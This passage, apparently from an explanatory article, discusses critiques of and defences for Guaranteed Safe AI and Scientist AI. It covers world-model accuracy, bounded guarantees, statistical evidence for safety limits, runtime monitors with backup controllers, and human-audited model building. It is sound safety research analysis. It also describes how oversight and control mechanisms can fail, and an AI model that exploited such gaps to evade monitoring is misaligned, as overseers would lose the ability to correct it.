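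A later version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), states this limit more explicitly. It proves, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but it measures danger against the best prediction from the available data rather than against the truth. It leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

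### Can anyone justify the world model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a guarantee only moves the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather work on the specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, sufficiently accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to get.

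Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to inspect an accurate model inside a powerful AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when the model describes human behaviour.

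*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that the world model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, the model could put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Similarly, a screening system could reject any virus with a protein that might let it enter human cells, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies.

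This is a good answer to the demand for exact starting conditions, but someone still has to show that the limit holds. If a builder raises the limit after every violation until past data satisfy it, the final pass is weak evidence that it will hold in future. Even if the limit was fixed in advance and held on 200 independent days, the violation rate could still be about 1.5 percent a day. A limit based on well-established physics has much better support.

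The defence quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that proving safety in an open world would require "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". The defence concedes that the approach suits some problems better than others, and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on individual people's actions.

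Dalrymple and colleagues, like the defence, also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If new observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Monitoring could catch a gradual change in how people drive. It offers less protection against a sudden disaster, because the first sign that the model is wrong may come too late for the backup to help.

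The defence also opposes fully automating the construction of world models, because the resulting guarantee would depend on any mistakes the AI made. Instead, it proposes narrow AI assistants that suggest changes and look for counterexamples, while human experts write models that other people can audit.
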